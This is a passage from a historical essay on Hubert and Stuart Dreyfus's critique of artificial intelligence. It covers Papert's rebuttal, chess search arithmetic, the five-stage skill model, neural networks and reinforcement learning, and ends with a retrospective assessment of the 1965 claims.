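The charge Papert considered most serious was that whenever Hubert saw one method fail, he concluded that no method could work. Hubert had said, for example, that computers would take too long to search enormous lists. This is true if the machine reads the entries one by one. In a telephone directory of a million names in random order, finding one name takes half a million steps on average. But if the names are in alphabetical order, a program can open the directory in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat until it finds the name, which takes about twenty steps.

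Hubert's argument about context had the same weakness, according to Papert. Hubert had written that since each word in a sentence helps to fix the meaning of the others, a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared this to a pair of equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither unknown can be determined before the other, yet anyone can add the two equations to get 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. He answered the argument about "danger" in chess by pointing out that programmers routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. To compute the factorial of 3, a program works down through 2 and 1 to 0, whose factorial is given, and then multiplies its way back up.

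These examples refute the general claim that mutual dependence defeats a computer, but they don't show that a program could handle the cases Hubert had in mind. The factorial works because each step leads to a smaller number and the last one has a known answer. Someone would have to find a definition of danger with the same property. Alphabetical order helps only a person who already knows which name to look up, and Hubert's bettor does not know in advance to look for an allergy to goldenrod. Papert acknowledged a version of this difficulty. He wrote that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could find the closest match to an item in a large list, and he agreed that resolving ambiguity in speech, pictures and text was a serious practical problem. He denied only that Hubert had explained why it was hard.

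Papert had a stronger case where a program already existed. Hubert had claimed that a computer could not see a line drawing of a transparent cube as facing first one way and then the other, since every point in the drawing would be equally explicit to it. At MIT, Adolfo Guzman had written a program that divided a drawing into solid objects. It looked for places where one edge ran into another to form a T. Each of these was ambiguous on its own, but the program combined them into an interpretation of the whole scene. Papert said it would be trivial to make the program switch between the two views of the cube.

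In 1972 Hubert Dreyfus answered a proposal of this kind from Minsky and Papert. He wrote that picking out particular angles and using them to guess at the whole was only another heuristic and not "wholistic in any interesting sense". He may have been right, but this was a narrower claim than the one he had made in the cube example, that the machine could not produce the interpretation. He was now saying that it would not produce it as people do.

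### Thirty moves and seven

Papert spent more time on chess and checkers than on any other example, because Hubert relied heavily on the difference between them to separate what computers could do from what they could not. Papert took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. A program that looks n turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately, must consider 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers.

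| Turns ahead | Checkers | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 6 | about 118,000 | 729 million |
| 10 | about 282 million | about 590 trillion |
| 20 | about 8 × 10¹⁶ | about 3.5 × 10²⁹ |

Hubert had written that in checkers a program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". The bottom row shows that this is wrong, since one such search would take about 2,500 years at a million sequences a second. Papert generously assumed only five moves per position and still calculated that a game would last centuries. He allowed that Hubert might have meant rare stretches where nearly every reply is forced, but chess has such stretches too.

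The number of possible move sequences therefore grows exponentially in both games, and both are far too large to search completely. With enough time for 300 million sequences, a program could look ten turns ahead in checkers and five in chess. That is a big practical difference, but there is no point in these figures at which chess becomes impossible. Papert added that Arthur Samuel's checkers program was good partly because Samuel had put more work into it than any equally gifted programmer had yet put into chess.

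Hubert Dreyfus kept the distinction in 1972. He argued that adding ever more chess knowledge to the routines that choose plausible moves would eventually bog a program down, and he cited Samuel's opinion that this was why no further progress had been reported for Greenblatt's program. But he now called how far heuristics could go in chess "an empirical question", which abandoned much of the position Papert had attacked. Later events supported Papert on chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

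### The charges against Simon

Papert defended Simon's honesty in the last chapter of the memo. Hubert had said that Newell, Shaw and Simon kept silent while their chess program lost, and that Simon then published an article in October 1962 giving the impression that his chess prediction had almost come true. Papert replied that the article was not about a computer program. Simon had tested whether people could find winning combinations by following a set of rules, which he called a program by analogy. Hubert had also complained that Simon mentioned but did not emphasise that the rules depended on continuing checks. Papert found this restriction clearly stated in four places.

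In February 1963, four months after the article, Newell, Shaw and Simon described all the existing chess programs as mediocre. Papert pointed out that Hubert knew this, because he quoted the description himself a few pages after accusing them of concealment. Their statement refutes the idea that they were hiding their results. But they took more than two years after the defeat of October 1960 to publish such a frank assessment, so Hubert had some grounds for complaining that they were slow.

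Papert also checked two of Hubert's quotations and found that both left out something important. Right after his remark about chess machines and the middle game, Wiener had said that when the machines went wrong they would "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Ashby had praised the proof about isosceles triangles for its simplicity, writing that it took about three lines.

According to Papert, no computer had found that proof. In 1956 Minsky had worked through some proposed rules by hand, which led him to compare the triangle with its mirror image. If the sides AB and AC are equal, then triangle ABC matches triangle ACB, since two sides and the angle between them are the same, and so the angles at B and C must be equal. As the story spread, people came to credit the discovery to a machine. Papert blamed Hubert for not noticing that Herbert Gelernter, whose program Ashby had credited, never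 mentioned the proof. But this also means that Ashby had praised a computer for something a person had done, which is a better example of exaggeration than the one Hubert thought he had found. Hubert repeated the quotation in 1972 with the same words missing.

Papert later told McCorduck that a third of the 1965 paper was "gossip" and that Hubert had deliberately taken every quotation out of context. The memo gives good reason to distrust some of the quotations, but it doesn't show that all of them were misleading or that Hubert meant to deceive anyone.

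### Hubert at MIT

Throughout the dispute Hubert taught at MIT, where Papert, Minsky and Greenblatt also worked. He later recalled that his colleagues in artificial intelligence "dared not be seen having lunch with me." Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA at MIT, had a similar memory. He openly rejected Hubert's arguments but thought his colleagues' treatment of him was childish. He made a point of eating with Hubert in public to show, he said, that "theirs was not the way to treat a human being." Both men gave these accounts long afterwards, but Weizenbaum's is somewhat more credible because he opposed Hubert's views.

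Anthony Oettinger, the translation researcher whose pessimism Hubert had quoted in 1965, made a similar complaint in his preface to the 1972 book. He wrote that Hubert's targets had "simply shouted loud" in response to his earlier work, when they should have corrected his mistakes publicly, gently but firmly. Papert had corrected many of them, though not gently. In the acknowledgments, Hubert named Papert, along with Stuart, among the readers without whom the book would have been easier to dismiss.

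## Stuart's own position, from the 1960s to the present

It is unclear what Stuart thought of artificial intelligence in the 1960s. His publications from those years deal with control and optimisation, and Hubert did not record his brother's opinions. Brey writes that RAND released "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" over Newell and Simon's objections, but it is also unclear whether Stuart took a side.

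For now, the evidence consists of the brothers' later writings, in which they credited the early predictions to Hubert, though a letter or lecture may still turn up. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that it was Hubert who entered the debate at MIT and predicted trouble for symbolic AI. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book, Hubert Dreyfus traced his work since 1965 to his own intuition, which came from studying Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein.

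Stuart may well have agreed with his brother from the start. But the argument he became known for draws on interviews with pilots and other research from the late 1970s, so he almost certainly did not make it in that form at RAND.

### Pilots and chess players

By the late 1970s both brothers were at Berkeley, and the Air Force gave them a grant to study how pilots respond to emergencies. *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1979) argued that rules could describe a beginner's flying but not an expert's. This seems to be the first publication in which Stuart took a position on artificial intelligence, though he wrote it with Hubert and there is no way to tell which sentences are his.

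The brothers pointed out that computer models could not recognise faces, read handwriting accurately or understand simple children's stories. Chess programmers had consulted grandmasters, yet their programs examined three million sequences of moves, compared with about 200 for a grandmaster, and still played only at expert level. The brothers attributed even this success to brute-force calculation, which the fixed rules of chess make possible. This was a milder view of computer chess than Hubert's in 1965, when he thought significant progress would have to wait for a different kind of computer.

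A year later, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) published a second report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*. It describes five stages from beginner to master, drawing on flight manuals, interviews with pilots, Adriaan de Groot's research on how chess players see the board, and David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz. The Dreyfuses revised the stages for their book *Mind over Machine* (1986), and the later version is better known.

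| Stage in 1986 | What the chess player does | Nearest stage in 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | adds up fixed values for the pieces and follows simple rules | Novice |
| Advanced beginner | recognises patterns such as a weak king's side | Competence |
| Competent | chooses a goal and judges the position by it | Proficiency |
| Proficient | sees at once what the position calls for, then works out how to do it | Proficiency |
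| Expert | sees the move | Expertise |

Suppose that a chess player can give up a bishop to capture a rook. A novice, who has learned to count a bishop as three points and a rook as five, makes the exchange. An advanced beginner may notice that losing the bishop would weaken the king's side, a weakness that is hard to define but easy to recognise after seeing enough examples. A competent player who has decided to attack may keep the bishop because the attack needs it. A proficient player sees that the position is right for an attack and has to think only about how to carry it out. A grandmaster sees the right move immediately.

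In a note, Hubert Dreyfus added that grandmasters check where their intuitive move leads before playing it and, if there is time, look at less plausible moves. They therefore still use the "counting out" he had described in 1965, as a check on intuition.

In 1980 the brothers called their fifth stage mastery, which described moments when an expert becomes so absorbed that he stops monitoring himself. They explained the order of the stages by four changes in the learner, who starts to recognise things from experience, then sees whole situations instead of parts, then decides by intuition instead of calculation, and finally stops watching his own performance. If these changes could happen in any order, there would be sixteen possible combinations. The brothers allowed only five because they held that each change depends on the ones before it, but they did not test this. A chess player who plays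 fast games might plausibly start moving by intuition long before he sees whole positions well.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of people's descriptions of what they do. The brothers defended relying on such descriptions by arguing that laboratory tasks remove the familiarity on which skill depends. They cited research on a puzzle in which people have to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of 24 people, 7 chose correctly when the rule concerned arbitrary symbols, and 22 did when they had to check whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp. The result shows how much familiarity helps, but it leaves open whether the people checking envelopes had stopped using rules or were using ones they knew better.

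### "The missing argument"

By 1979 Hubert Dreyfus thought that common sense consists mainly of know-how for dealing with things and people. He doubted that anyone could write this know-how down as facts and rules, but he had no answer to researchers who assumed that a skill was itself a large set of rules. In 1992 he wrote that Stuart had "provided the missing argument". Learners begin with rules, which is why the assumption seems plausible, but those rules need not play any part in using the skill later.

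Edward Feigenbaum, Simon's former student, had argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Hubert replied that this was like claiming a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. The comparison is funny but not quite fair, since a rule, unlike training wheels, could still be in use without anyone being able to see it.

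The brothers had already tried to answer this objection in 1979, arguing that if the rules had merely become unconscious, an expert's performance would not change so much in style or improve so dramatically. They added that skilled people who start focusing on the elementary steps do worse than beginners, and that touch typists cannot remember which finger types a "b".

All these observations are compatible with unconscious rules. Performance might improve because the rules run faster without attention, or because practice has added better ones. Attending to a step could disrupt a routine that normally runs by itself, and a typist might be unaware of a rule that still guides the finger. In 1980 the brothers cited experiments by Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin in which a sequence of mental operations became automatic after enough repetition, which is close to what their critics were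 proposing.

An Air Force study that they quoted supports them somewhat better. Student pilots checked their instruments in a systematic order. Their instructors noticed wrong readings faster and more accurately, but the researchers could find no pattern in how the instructors scanned the instruments. The instructors had evidently stopped following the students' procedure, though they might have been following a more complicated one that the researchers missed.

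Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) conceded that no argument in principle ruled out the brain storing patterns as abstract rules, but they thought there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" that it did. Stuart's argument therefore put the burden of proof on researchers, who could no longer point to the rules in a textbook and assume that they explained what an expert does.

Newell and Simon offered a different defence, that nobody had proposed a specific alternative. The brothers suggested that the brain might recognise situations in the way an optical hologram recognises objects. Such a hologram can pick out an object in a scene when light reflected from a similar object falls on it, without anyone listing the features that the two share. They proposed testing this by flashing Chinese characters at fluent readers. Complicated characters should take longer to recognise if readers identified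 them by their features, but no longer than simple ones if readers used something like a hologram. In 1992, however, Hubert called the hologram idea "somewhat vague and implausible", and admitted that nobody had found anything like a hologram in the brain.

*Mind over Machine* was a response to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow field such as diagnosing blood diseases. Its working title was *Putting Computers in Their Place*, according to Science 85. Its position, according to a summary in *IEEE Expert* listed under Dreyfus, Dreyfus and Zadeh, is that computers can be valuable aids but never substitutes for the human mind. The brothers also correctly predicted that Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which was meant to produce intelligent machines within ten years, would fail. Japan closed the project in 1992 and conceded that it had made little difference to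 the world computer market.

### Neural networks

The brothers found the alternative they had been looking for in neural networks. A network learns from examples of situations and responses, so nobody has to write down the rules that connect them. They later wrote that their 1986 model of skill had "cried out for connectionist implementation", meaning implementation as a neural network.

In their 1988 essay, Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus argued that researchers had given up on networks too early. In the late 1950s, Rosenblatt's perceptron had seemed as promising as Newell and Simon's programs. From about 1965, Minsky and Papert circulated drafts of a book on what perceptrons could not do. They proved, for example, that a single-layer network could not determine whether an odd or even number of points was lit unless it was impractically large. The Dreyfus brothers accepted the proof but pointed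 out that it did not cover networks with more layers, which most researchers also abandoned. They blamed a philosophical tradition in which every subject is assumed to break down into simple elements. They also acknowledged the more practical reason that networks needed an immense amount of calculation for simple tasks, while symbolic programs were already proving theorems.

The brothers did not expect networks to succeed quickly. They worried mainly about how a network would generalise from its examples. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 will probably continue with 8, because each number is double the last. But 7 also fits, if the steps grow by one each time. A network that answered 7 would have found a real pattern, but not the one its designer intended. Designers could restrict a network to the patterns they considered reasonable, but it would then depend on their good sense, which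 would not carry over to new contexts. The brothers thought that a network might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, before it generalised as people do. They wrote that network research might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

Hubert's introduction to the new edition records Stuart's views from 1992. Hubert wrote that the "we" in its second half was literal, because his brother had made "indispensable contributions" to it. They withdrew their 1988 essay's argument that a network's internal units do not represent stable features of a subject, since one more correction would change what the units represent. Hubert now saw that this begged the question, because a network that had found the right features would need no further correction. He relied instead on NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. Researchers had trained it several times from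 different random starting points and found no consistent set of features inside it. This showed that a machine could acquire a skill without anyone finding a theory of it, though human experts might still work differently.

Stuart's influence is clearest in the pages on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the costs and rewards of its own actions. The example is a device that has to learn the shortest route across a city to a point B. For each intersection i it keeps an estimate V(i) of the distance still to go. When the estimates are right, they satisfy

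V(i) = min over j of [d(i, j) + V(j)]

where j is any neighbouring intersection and d(i, j) is the distance to it. Suppose that the device thinks it is nine blocks from B. It drives three blocks to the next intersection, where its estimate is four. The whole trip now looks like seven blocks, so it lowers the first estimate towards seven and becomes more likely to choose that direction next time. A note in the introduction identifies this as a form of dynamic programming, the method on which Stuart had written a book with Bellman thirty years earlier. Bellman's calculation needs a complete map, whereas the device corrects its estimates as it travels.

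A backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro had trained in this way impressed the brothers. It played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player without expert advice. They called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction", but saw two large obstacles. The first was again generalisation, since in most real problems a program will meet far more situations than it can practise.

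The second obstacle was relevance, which Hubert had illustrated in 1965 with the example of a bettor. Suppose a baseball manager has to choose between two batters. One has the lower average overall but the higher average in day games, and does badly against left-handed pitchers. The manager has to know which of these facts counts today. A program could collect statistics on every combination of facts, but twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. The brothers thought the brain had enough connections to gather statistics on the necessary scale, but no foreseeable computer did. They accepted that engineers could in principle copy what the brain does, but considered substantial progress "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

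Stuart returned to the skill model in June 2004 in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004). He called the model his own, "developed in collaboration with" Hubert, which agrees with what Hubert had written in 1992. An undated item under Stuart's name, from after his retirement, is titled *The Widely Touted Idea of Artificial Intelligence in Computers Is a Misconception*. The title suggests that he remained a sceptic, but without a date it is impossible to tell which systems he had in mind.

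### The claims of 1965 in late 2026

If Hubert meant in his 1965 paper that digital computers could not do the things he listed, he was wrong. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 fulfilled Simon's chess prediction thirty years late. AI programs have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, fulfilling Simon's prediction that a computer would find and prove an important new theorem. Programs translate well between many languages, recognise faces and correctly interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen.

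The programs behind most of these results are neural networks, so a defender of Hubert could argue that they are the different kind of machine he asked for. He conceded in 1965 that a digital computer could simulate a brain, and in 1992 he denied that a computer simulating a network was manipulating symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. But he also argued in 1965 that digital computers would fail at these tasks because they work with separate, unambiguous items. Computers running neural networks still work with such items, which are now billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and they have succeeded at the tasks.

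The paper holds up better as a claim that hand-written rules would not be enough. The biggest attempt to show otherwise was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down the millions of everyday facts that people take for granted. Lenat gave it a 60 per cent chance of success, and Hubert Dreyfus predicted in 1992 that it would fail. Cyc never came close to the general understanding that Lenat wanted, and the programs that now answer everyday questions learned to do so from enormous amounts of text. In 1985 Hubert had offered to bet, in Science 85, that within twenty years researchers would either be clearly on the right track or have lost interest, and he suspected they would have given up. He was roughly right about hand-written common sense, but researchers did not give up on artificial intelligence as a whole.

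Chess is an exception even to this reading. People wrote most of the rules Deep Blue used to judge positions, and those rules, combined with enough search, beat Kasparov. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Its network picks out promising moves, and a search then follows them up. Hubert described a similar division of labour in 1965, between "zeroing in" and "counting out", but he expected a person to do the zeroing in.

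The brothers' later doubts about networks have held up less well than their doubts about rules. They were right that networks sometimes learn a pattern their designers did not intend, and right to expect a long wait after 1992. But language models generalise well across a very wide range of subjects without a humanlike body, needs or emotions. Lenat once cited a woman who was blind from birth and could not read braille with her hands, but who acquired common sense from books read to her. Hubert answered that she still had a body and an imagination, which might be necessary for learning even from books. Neither has proved necessary for answering questions about the everyday world.

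Engineers train these networks by backpropagation, the same backward sweep that Stuart published for control problems in 1962, applied to billions of connections instead of a short sequence of decisions. The brothers explained the method in a footnote to their 1988 essay without mentioning Stuart's 1962 article, but Stuart pointed out the link in 1990.
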